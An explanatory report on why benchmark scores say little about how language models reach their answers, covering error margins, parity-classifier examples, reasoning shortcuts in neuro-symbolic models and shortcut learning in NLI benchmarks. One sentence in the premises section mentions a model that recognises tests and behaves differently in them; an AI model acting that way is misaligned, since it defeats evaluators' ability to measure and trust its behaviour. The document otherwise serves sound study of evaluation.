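# The limits of behavioural testing of language models

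## What a benchmark score measures

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and gives text as output. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given any text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the network on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, by gradually adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

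Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. To find out what a model can do, people mostly give it questions and mark the answers. This is behavioural evaluation, which means judging a model only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. In the survey's notation, the model is a function f from inputs to outputs, and the evidence is a list of pairs (x, f(x)) for the inputs x in a finite test set.

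Behavioural evaluations usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes one current example, Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of question writers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the exam has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. To score a model on a benchmark like this, an evaluator sends it each question and marks its final answer 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these marks is the model's accuracy, the proportion of questions it gets right.

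### How close the score is to the truth

The statistics behind such a score come from an older, simpler setting, in which a researcher randomly splits one pool of labelled examples, trains a model on one part and tests it on the other. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* treats this split, together with ranking models by their test scores, as the simple trick that machine learning depends on. The split is necessary because a program that only memorises its training items gets all of them right and may get nothing else right. The held-out part is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set, meaning that its items are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training items. A distribution here means how likely each possible item is to appear.

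Call the model's true accuracy *a*. This is the probability that it answers correctly when a fresh item comes from the distribution. Nobody can observe *a* directly. What the evaluator has is the measured accuracy *â* on n items, and estimating *a* from *â* is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the sample can mislead:

P( |*â* − *a*| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

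Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a university textbook, turns this around to get a margin of error. Choose a tolerated risk δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin of error is √(ln(2/δ)/2,000), or about 0.043. If a model scores 90% on 1,000 independent items, the interval for its true accuracy is therefore 85.7% to 94.3%. Intervals computed this way miss the true accuracy at most 5% of the time. Because the margin is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes 4,000 items, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 18,400.

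Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true accuracy is. Evaluators usually prefer the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score. For right-or-wrong marks it is √(*â*(1−*â*)/n), and 1.96 standard errors either way give an approximate 95% interval. A score of 90% on 1,000 items therefore has a margin of 1.9 points either way. Some well-known benchmarks are much smaller. HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 problems, so a score of 85% has a margin of about 5.5 points. Differences between models are often smaller than the noise. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a statistics library of the same name, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

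Perfect scores need separate treatment, because the standard-error formula wrongly gives them a margin of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent items is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with no errors in 1,000 items has an error rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 3,000 wrong answers per million.

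Neither formula contains anything about the model itself. The margin is 4.3 points for both a lookup table and a network with a trillion weights. An evaluator can therefore get a guarantee about a system without understanding it, but the guarantee holds only under certain premises.

### The premises

**Use resembles the test.** *a* is an accuracy on one particular distribution, and the guarantee covers only inputs from that distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to deal with Twitter posts: both are in English, and accuracy can change dramatically. Deployment can also change the inputs. If a network operator uses predictions of congestion to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them breaks the premise too. (Strictly, the bound requires a match between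 the test and later use. A match with the training data makes a good score more likely, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.)

It is often unclear what distribution a modern benchmark's questions come from. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, for example, competed for a $500,000 prize pool by writing questions meant to be hard, and nobody drew those questions at random from a larger set. Miller supposes that the questions came from an infinite, unseen population of similar ones. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that people confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. By NIST's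 analysis, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score want generalized accuracy, and they have to assume that the wider population is well defined.

Benchmark questions are not always independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points instead of 0.44. A standard error three times larger corresponds to a sample about nine times smaller, so the 9,622 questions provided roughly as much information as a thousand independent ones.

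The items also have to be independent of the model. If test questions leaked into the training data (test-set contamination), the bound no longer applies. A milder version of the problem comes from using the test to choose a model. Someone who tries 100 candidates on the same 1,000 items and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. Seldin corrects for this by replacing ln(1/δ) in the one-sided bound with ln(M/δ) for M candidates. With 100 candidates, the amount by which the test may overstate the winner's performance grows from 3.9 points to 6.2. Any data used to choose between models has this problem, even if it is called a "test set".

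Accuracy is an average that gives every mistake the same weight. Seldin describes a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Over 1,000 cases, an alarm that misses one fire and makes no other mistake has 99.9% accuracy and costs its owner 3,000,000 kroner. An alarm that catches every fire but raises 100 false alarms has 90% accuracy and costs 200,000. An average also doesn't show where the errors are. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the distribution, a model can fail on every instance of it and still score 99%. A shortcut, meaning a rule that matches the intended one on most test items and fails elsewhere, can go undetected this way.

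A benchmark score tells us nothing about how the model produces its answers. Hoeffding's bound applies to marks of 0 and 1, which depend on how the outputs compare with reference answers, not on the steps that produced them.

### Function and algorithm

Computer scientists distinguish the function a system computes from the algorithm it uses. The function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, and the algorithm is the procedure for getting from one to the other. To multiply 12 by 25, one person adds up twelve 25s, another does long multiplication, and a third divides 12 hundreds by four. All three get 300. The first two procedures work for every pair of positive whole numbers, so they compute the same function by different algorithms. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which of the two was used.

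A benchmark score estimates how often the function a model computes agrees with the correct one, with each input weighted by how likely it is to come up. It does not identify the model's function. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so a test of 1,000 multiplications checks about one pair in 810 million. Two models can also both score 95% but make their mistakes on different items, which means they compute different functions.

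Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, compare working out a model's mechanism from its benchmark scores to reconstructing a bicycle's gear system from data on how well the bicycle performs, which nobody could do. Barez and colleagues make the same point about models, and worry that of two models with identical input–output behaviour, one may rely on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on brittle ones.

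If a benchmark's inputs are representative of those a model will receive in use, a model with 99% accuracy on the benchmark will be right 99% of the time in use, whatever algorithm it runs. The algorithm matters when the benchmark may not be representative, because it also determines the model's answers to untested inputs, and a score on one distribution does not limit the error rate on another. How much the algorithm matters therefore depends on how much the inputs in use will differ from those in the test.

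### The practical case for behavioural evaluation

Evaluators have good reasons to rely on behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues, whose survey is about looking inside models, describe behavioural methods as fast, inexpensive and scalable. These methods only require running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers. A developer can repeat the same test on each new version, screen for obvious safety problems, and use the results to decide which behaviours to examine more closely. Internal analysis takes computing power and a good deal of researchers' time, and its explanations are often incomplete.

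Scores are also comparable across models that have nothing in common internally. Holtzman and colleagues criticise benchmarks because they rarely reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, but still consider them the best way to coordinate comparisons between laboratories and expect that to last indefinitely. To argue for black-box testing, they imagine a "Newformer", a new kind of model that outperforms today's transformers (the standard design for language models) and shares none of their parts. Methods that depend on a transformer's internal parts would probably be useless on it, but a test of whether a translation system copes with spelling mistakes would work as soon as the Newformer was released. Something similar has already happened with recurrent networks, the earlier design. Researchers had developed ways to visualise the gates inside them, and transformers have no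 such gates.

Many leading models are available only through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. The company keeps the weights, and without them outsiders cannot inspect or alter the model's internal activity. They can still run behavioural evaluations, which need only the text. NIST tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks this way.

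The records from such a test can contain more information than a single percentage. In NIST's analysis, the models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. On questions about simple tables of data, they tended to be consistently right or wrong on a given question, and more of the variation was between questions. When asked whether logical arguments were valid, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

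## A worked example: classifiers for even and odd numbers

Parity (whether a whole number is even or odd) is about the simplest question that a rule can answer, and nobody disputes the answers. In decimal notation, the last digit determines parity. For example, 798 is 790 + 8, and every multiple of ten is even, so 798 is even because 8 is. An evaluator can easily write an answer key of any length. This makes parity convenient for comparing a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "even" and "odd") with the intended rule, the one the test's designers want it to have learned.

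Write r(x) for the intended rule's answer to the number x and s(x) for the classifier's answer. Let Δ be the set of numbers on which the two differ. Each number in Δ is a counterexample. If the test items come from a distribution D, then

accuracy of s on D = P_D( s(x) = r(x) ) = 1 − P_D(Δ)

The two rules determine Δ, and the distribution determines how often a test item lands in it. When a classifier has an excellent score, Δ may therefore be large but mostly outside the test distribution, so small that test items rarely land in it, or empty.

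### Disagreement outside the test distribution

If the tens digit and the units digit have the same parity in 98% of the items in a data set, as they do in 24, 571 and 806, a classifier that reads only the tens digit scores 98%. Here Δ contains every number whose last two digits differ in parity, and those numbers make up 2% of the data. A test of 1,000 items drawn from the same source would measure the score to within about 0.9 points.

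On uniformly drawn numbers, half of the 100 possible two-digit endings mix an odd digit with an even one, so the same classifier scores 50%, no better than a coin. On a test made only of numbers such as 38 and 798 it scores 0%. Their tens digits are odd and the numbers are even. (People sometimes call 798 odd too, which a later section takes up.)

A shortcut's score on any test is the share of items on which it agrees with the intended rule. For the tens-digit reader, this is the share of numbers whose last two digits are both odd or both even, which is a property of the data set. If a fifth of the numbers in use were drawn uniformly and the rest resembled the test, its accuracy would be 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50%, or 88.4%.

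A second classifier might read the last digit but give the wrong answer on a random 2% of inputs. It also scores 98%, both on this test and on all the others. Each classifier makes about 20 mistakes in a test of 1,000 items, but the tens-digit reader makes all of its mistakes on numbers with mismatched digits. An evaluator who reads those mistakes could work out the shortcut.

That clue disappears if the digits match in all of the data. Both rules then score 100%, so there are no mistakes to examine, and nothing in the training data favours either rule. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when many models fit the training data and get the same test score but behave differently on other data.

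### Disagreement on rare inputs

Suppose a classifier goes by the last digit, except that it labels every number ending in 38 odd. One number in 100 has that ending, so the classifier is 99% accurate on uniformly sampled numbers. Its chance of labelling 300 such numbers without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. This agrees with the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate after 300 items without an error.

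A classifier that is wrong on one number in a million is much harder to catch. It passes a test of 10,000 items with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 99%. An evaluator would need about three million items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Whether such an error matters depends on who chooses the inputs. With a million random queries a day, the classifier makes about one mistake a day, which most users would accept. But someone who knows a number it gets wrong can cause an error on every query by sending that number each time.

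Random testing treats a strange exception like the one for 38 as no less likely than any other flaw, but training may not produce strange exceptions very often. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out a standard result that makes this precise. A wrong rule with error rate p fits n random examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). There are at most 2ᵏ rules that take k bits to describe, so short rules have few competitors that could fit by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule of k bits that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most

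( k ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.7%. The result gives some support for trusting test scores, because a learner biased towards short rules is unlikely to add an exception for 38 that isn't needed to fit the data. It does not rule out the tens-digit reader, because "read the tens digit" is as short as "read the last digit". Yang and colleagues note that two rules can both fit the training data and have similar guarantees while giving different answers on other inputs.

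### No disagreement at all

One program uses a number's last digit to classify it as even or odd. Another subtracts two repeatedly until it reaches 0 or 1, then answers "even" for 0 and "odd" for 1. Given 798, it reaches 0 after 399 subtractions. Subtracting two never changes a number's parity, so the programs agree on every whole number from 0 upwards. They compute the same function by different algorithms, and no one could tell from the answers alone, even an infinite list of them, which program produced them.

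The two programs do differ in running time. Once the last-digit reader has found the end of a number, it does about the same work for any number. The other program needs x/2 subtractions for the number x. If x is around 10²⁰ and the computer does a billion subtractions a second, the program takes about 1,600 years to answer.

An outsider can measure a program's running time without looking inside it, which is a good reason to count running time as behaviour. But behavioural evaluation, as defined earlier, looks only at outputs, so by that definition running time is extra evidence. The distinction is not sharp, because running time can affect outputs when there is a deadline. If both programs have one second to answer, the subtracting program gives no answer for numbers above about two billion, so the two programs' outputs differ.

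Timing narrows down the possible programs but doesn't identify one. A programmer could add a pause to the program that reads the last digit, making it as slow as the one that subtracts. A program that checks whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 takes about as long as one that checks for 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and then reverses the result. Timing is even less informative for language models, because a standard transformer does practically the same amount of arithmetic for each token whichever digits the number contains. A one-word answer therefore takes about the same time whatever method the weights encode.

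### Number parity and bit-string parity

Computer scientists also use "parity" for a different task. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is even if it contains an even number of 1s, and odd otherwise. In binary, 38 is 100110. The last bit is 0, so the number is even, but the string has three 1s, so its bit-string parity is odd.

Number parity depends only on the last digit, while bit-string parity depends on every bit. A rule that ignores one bit of a string gives the same answer to any two strings that differ only in that bit. The correct answers differ, so the rule is right on exactly one of the two. Since all the strings can be paired this way, the rule scores 50% on uniformly drawn strings, even if it uses the other 999 bits of a 1,000-bit string perfectly. For number parity, ignoring the last digit has the same effect, but ignoring all the others does no harm. Success on one of these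 tasks is therefore poor evidence about the other, and large language models' failures on bit strings, which a later section covers, do not show that they cannot classify 38 as even and 39 as odd.

### Wrong digits, right sums

The classifiers so far are imaginary, but trained networks end up in the same situations. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) studies models that combine a neural network with a fixed logical rule. In one task, the network receives two images of handwritten digits and outputs its reading of each, and a fixed program adds the readings. Training supplies only the correct sum. If the training set contains only certain pairs, the network can get every sum right while misreading the digits. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

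Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested this with a data set called MNIST-EvenOdd, after MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It contains 16 of the 100 possible ordered pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Write α(d) for the network's reading of the digit d. The readings fit every training sum if they solve these equations:

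- α(0) + α(6) = 6, α(2) + α(8) = 10, α(4) + α(6) = 10, α(4) + α(8) = 12
- α(1) + α(5) = 6, α(3) + α(7) = 10, α(1) + α(9) = 10, α(3) + α(9) = 12

The two lines share no digits, so each can be solved separately. For the even digits, suppose the network reads 8 as 8 − k. The fourth equation then gives α(4) = 4 + k, the third gives α(6) = 6 − k, the first gives α(0) = k and the second gives α(2) = 2 + k. Every reading must be between 0 and 9, so k must be at least 0 because α(0) = k, and at most 5 because α(4) = 4 + k. This leaves six solutions, and only k = 0 is correct.

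| k | Reading of 0 | of 2 | of 4 | of 6 | of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The odd digits work the same way. The readings of 1 and 3 are too high by an amount m, from 0 to 5, and those of 5, 7 and 9 are too low by the same amount. Combining the even and odd digits gives 6 × 6 = 36 ways to read the digits that fit all the training sums, and 35 of them are wrong.

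The published figure is different. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues count seven solutions for each half and 49 in all, and *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 49. The count wrongly excludes α(8) = 3, the last row of the table, which satisfies all four equations and is the misreading that Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues found in trained models. It also includes α(8) = 2 and α(8) = 9, which would require the network to read a 4 as 10 and a 0 as −1, respectively.

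When k is odd, the network reads every even digit as an odd one. A parity classifier built on those readings would misclassify all five even digits. The sums still stay correct because two odd numbers, like two even numbers, add up to an even number.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of model, which nearly always learned a wrong solution. They gave each kind an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false identifications. The average scores were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 for the sums, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the digits. In the best runs, two of the three kinds of model read all ten digits as only three different ones. Exactly two of the 36 solutions do this. One (k = 3, m = 2) reads every digit as 3, 5 or 7, and the other (k = 2, m = 3) reads every digit as 2, 4 or 6.

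In theory, labelled images of 4s and 9s solve the problem, because if the network learns from them to recognise both digits, k and m must both be 0. In practice, training with those labels alone failed to find this solution, even though it was the only one that fitted, and the digit scores were 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2. Adding a penalty that pushes the network to use all ten digits raised them to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

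New pairs of digits usually expose a misreading. A pair of zeros, for instance, gives the sum 2k instead of 0. The pairs 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 are also missing from the training set, but all six readings of the even digits give the correct sum for both, because one digit is read as k too high and the other as k too low. An out-of-distribution test, whose items come from a different distribution than the training items, detects a shortcut only if some of its items fall in Δ.

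Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues ran an out-of-distribution test on a smaller data set, MNIST-Half, and their results are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. The training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that gets these sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it can misread 2, 3 and 4 in two ways, each of which gets all three digits wrong. Counting both orders of each pair, 0s and 1s make up six of every 14 digits, so a network with either misreading should get 43% of the digits right. Of the 18 ordered pairs outside the training set, it should get only 1 + 1 right, which is 5.6%. The trained models scored at least 90% on familiar sums, about 43% on the digits and barely above 0% on unfamiliar sums.

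The obvious remedy is to train on every possible pair. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) explains why this works for addition. If the training set covers all the sums and the network processes each digit separately, only the correct reading of the digits fits the data. Two copies of a digit d get the same reading, and the two readings must add up to 2d, so each must be d.

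Training on every possible input does not help when the answer carries too little information. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also trained models to compute the parity of three-bit strings, using all eight possible strings. The network outputs its own version of the three bits, and a fixed program computes the parity of that version. Four of the strings are even and four are odd, so the network can map each string to any string of the same parity and still give the right answer on all eight. There are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 such mappings. For each of three methods, the researchers collected 30 models with near-perfect answers, and all 90 models had the bits wrong. No models had the bits wrong when the researchers forced the network to treat each bit separately and in the same way.

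Even that restriction would fail on a task in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), where pairs of handwritten digits are labelled only by whether their sum is even or odd. A reading fits every possible pair if it preserves the parity of all ten digits or reverses the parity of all ten. In either case each digit has five possible readings, so there are 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, solutions. No test of the even/odd labels can tell them apart, just as no test of answers separates the last-digit reader from the subtracting program. The network's confidence is no guide either, because Bortolotti and colleagues warn that models with reasoning shortcuts give confident but wrong readings even when their labels are highly accurate.

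### A planted shortcut

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the researchers restricted the data but did not choose which shortcuts the networks learned. Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in a task about even numbers so they could check whether a model used it. They trained small transformers, with about 10 million weights, to evaluate expressions such as is_even(add(Z, Y)), where Z and Y are smaller expressions. All arithmetic keeps only the last digit, because that digit determines whether a number is even.

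The models learned from the same calculations but worked in two ways. A chain-of-thought model, which writes out its intermediate steps, keeps the entire record of the calculation so far in its context. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

The planted shortcut was the position of the final answer in the full record. The researchers kept only training examples in which an even or odd position matched the correct label, so a model could learn to answer from the position and ignore the numbers. For the out-of-distribution test, they kept only examples in which the relationship was reversed. In terms of the tens-digit example, the shortcut agreed with the intended rule on 100% of the training items and 0% of the test items.

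On 300 examples from the training distribution, both models scored 100%. By the rule of three, this puts their error rates on that distribution below about 1%. On 300 reversed examples, the recursive model scored 99.7% and the chain-of-thought model 9.7%.

Yang and colleagues also report a "shortcut rate", the share of out-of-distribution examples on which the chain-of-thought model gave the shortcut's answer. For is_even it was 90.3%. Because there are only two possible answers and the shortcut's answer is always wrong on these examples, the shortcut rate equals the error rate and adds no evidence beyond the accuracy of 9.7%. A model that had learned nothing useful would guess and score around 50%, so a score of 9.7% shows that the model is systematically wrong.

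The shortcut rate is more informative in the other tasks, where the answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and there are nine possible wrong answers. In one of them, the model could copy a number that appeared earlier in the record instead of computing the answer. When that number no longer matched the answer, the chain-of-thought model was right 7.0% of the time and gave the copied number 92.7% of the time. Random errors would have been spread over all nine wrong digits.

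Yang and colleagues define a shortcut more strictly than this report does, as a rule that fits all of the training data and has a shorter description than the intended rule. They prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can represent the recursive model's rule with little overhead. The chain-of-thought model could therefore have learned the right rule, but the training examples did not favour it.

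The recursive model did better because its position count restarts in each new context, so it had no access to the position in the full record and could not learn the shortcut. The researchers deliberately designed their tasks this way, and left out variants in which the recursive model could recover this information and learn the same shortcut. The experiment is strong evidence that a network with a perfect test score can be following the wrong rule. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training data contain such a convenient shortcut, or whether recursive models are safer in general.

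### A parity detector that depends on how numbers are written

A low score on a parity test can be as hard to interpret as a high one. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (Mutlu, 2026) describes a deliberately roundabout classifier. The classifier writes each integer from 0 to 10,000 as 32 bits and treats the bits as a signal. A wavelet transform, a tool from signal processing, splits the signal into coarse and fine components. For each component, the classifier measures the average strength, sorts the numbers into two clusters, and scores each cluster by its proportion of odd numbers. It averages these scores to decide whether a number is odd.

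An earlier version of the study reported an accuracy of 69.67%. Mutlu re-examined it and found label leakage, because the evaluation marked the answers with the same labels that had set the clusters' scores. With a separate cluster for every number, the classifier would have memorised the answers.

The revised study used 8,000 numbers to choose and fit the classifier and kept 2,001 for a final test. The classifier scored 84.26% on that test, with a 95% interval of 82.60% to 85.79%. This is higher than the leaky score, probably because the classifier's settings also changed, so the difference between the two scores does not measure the effect of the leak.

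The classifier scored 84% on parity, although the last bit of the input gives the correct answer. When Mutlu masked that bit, accuracy fell to 48.15%, which is about chance, so the classifier does depend on it. But the classifier mixes that bit with others, and how well it recovers the answer depends on the bit's position. Swapping the last bit with another keeps the same information in the input, yet when Mutlu swapped it with the first, accuracy rose from 83.20% to 98.60% on the validation numbers, which are set aside for comparing settings. In many of the positions in between, accuracy was roughly 53% to 75%.

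Without refitting, the classifier was also less accurate on larger numbers. Its accuracy fell to 79.98% on numbers from 10,001 to 20,000 and to 59.69% on numbers from 100,001 to a million. In the latter range, it labelled 360,567 of the 450,000 even numbers as odd, so it was right on only about 20% of them. It mislabelled just 2,217 of the 450,000 odd numbers, so a test containing only those numbers would have given an accuracy of 99.5%.

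## Shortcuts in language models

The tens-digit classifier scores 98% on one data set and 0% on another because its rule is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on out-of-distribution tests that the intended rule would pass.

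They reach this definition by elimination. Most possible rules don't fit the training data. Some of those that do are overfitted, which means they give right answers for the training items but wrong ones for new items from the same distribution. The remaining rules pass an i.i.d. test, and they include both the intended rule and the shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. The network could classify these pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer.

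A model that has memorised leaked test items (contamination) also scores well without the intended rule, but only on those items. An evaluator can check for this by drawing fresh items from the same distribution, where memorised answers do not help but a shortcut works as well as before. Unlike random errors, which can occur on any item, a shortcut's errors occur where it disagrees with the intended rule. Missing ability is a separate problem, in which the model's design could not carry out the intended rule even with ideal training data.

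The same rule can be a shortcut or a legitimate rule of thumb. It is legitimate if the people relying on it know it is approximate and have decided that this is good enough. For some tasks, a model is supposed to learn correlations. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sentiment analysis, where a program should learn that the word "happy" usually signals a positive text. A program that does logic, however, should never rely on such correlations.

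Contamination is hard to isolate in practice. *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) compares software tests that GPT-5 and three other models wrote for two databases. LevelDB's code is public and almost certainly in the models' training data, while SAP HANA's is proprietary. The main measure was the mutation score, the share of planted bugs that the tests catch. Given only the source code, all four models scored 100% on LevelDB, but the best score on SAP HANA was 10.25%. The best SAP HANA score rose to 25.14% when the models also received the files that the code depends on.

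Bekmyradov and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation, and show a generated test that is nearly a copy of an original one. But LevelDB's own tests score only 52.79%, so copying them does not explain the generated tests' score of 100%. The SAP HANA component is more than three times as long as LevelDB, so some of the gap may reflect greater difficulty. Testing a model on new items can separate memorisation from ability only if the new items are as hard as the old ones.

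### A cue that works wherever the model is used

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was there. If a health service uses this classifier only in the original hospitals, and their pneumonia rates stay the same, its accuracy in use will match its test score.

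The rule is still a shortcut because it fails on out-of-distribution tests, and the definition doesn't require such inputs to occur in use. Reading a number's last digit to find its parity is just as simple, but it isn't a shortcut because it can't fail any test. Relying on the hospital token is a shortcut that doesn't reduce accuracy until a hospital changes its tokens or an epidemic changes the disease rates, and neither change can be predicted from the test score.

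Whether a cue counts as a shortcut also depends on what the classifier is for. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The local pneumonia rate is a good cue for a planner predicting how many beds each hospital will need. It doesn't help a doctor decide whether a particular patient has pneumonia, because the doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in.

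### Clues in the hypothesis

Much of the early evidence about shortcuts in language models comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise, it decides whether the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). To build SNLI, a large NLI data set from 2015, researchers showed crowd workers a premise, usually a photo caption, and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

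In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which should make the task impossible. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, a later data set with more varied text, it scored 53.9% against 35.4%.

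The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation such as "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or an adjective, which made it longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, where the sample premise described two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors.

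A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that other models use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models that saw both premise and hypothesis scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The split supports a weaker claim, because the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the hard items by construction. A model that gets 72.7% of them right must be doing something this classifier does not, and the hard items may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the clues.

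Other data sets share SNLI's flaw. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that models given only the hypothesis significantly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten data sets. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI items and 88% on items written by GPT-4. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a harder benchmark, but in two of its three rounds a strong model of the time did little better with the premise than without it.

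### The word-overlap heuristic

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether trained natural language inference (NLI) models use a specific shortcut, which is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This assumption fails, for example, when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor".

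Of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, 2,158 support this heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly with another shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears. If counterexamples are equally rare in MNLI's development set, which researchers use for scoring, only six or seven of its 9,815 items contradict the heuristic. Getting all of them wrong would lower a model's score by less than 0.1 percentage points.

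McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. In some pairs, which target narrower versions of the heuristic, the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise (a subsequence) or a complete grammatical unit within it (a constituent). For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the subsequence "the actor danced" but doesn't entail it.

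The researchers tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that developers adapted to particular tasks by further training (fine-tuning). All four were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. Random errors would not be so one-sided. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whether or not the answer was entailment.

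To find out whether the models were missing an ability, the researchers retrained them with 30,000 extra examples like those in HANS. Three of the four then did very well on HANS, so they had been capable of better answers all along. The fourth ignores word order by design, and it still failed where the answer depended on order because it lacked the ability to use it.

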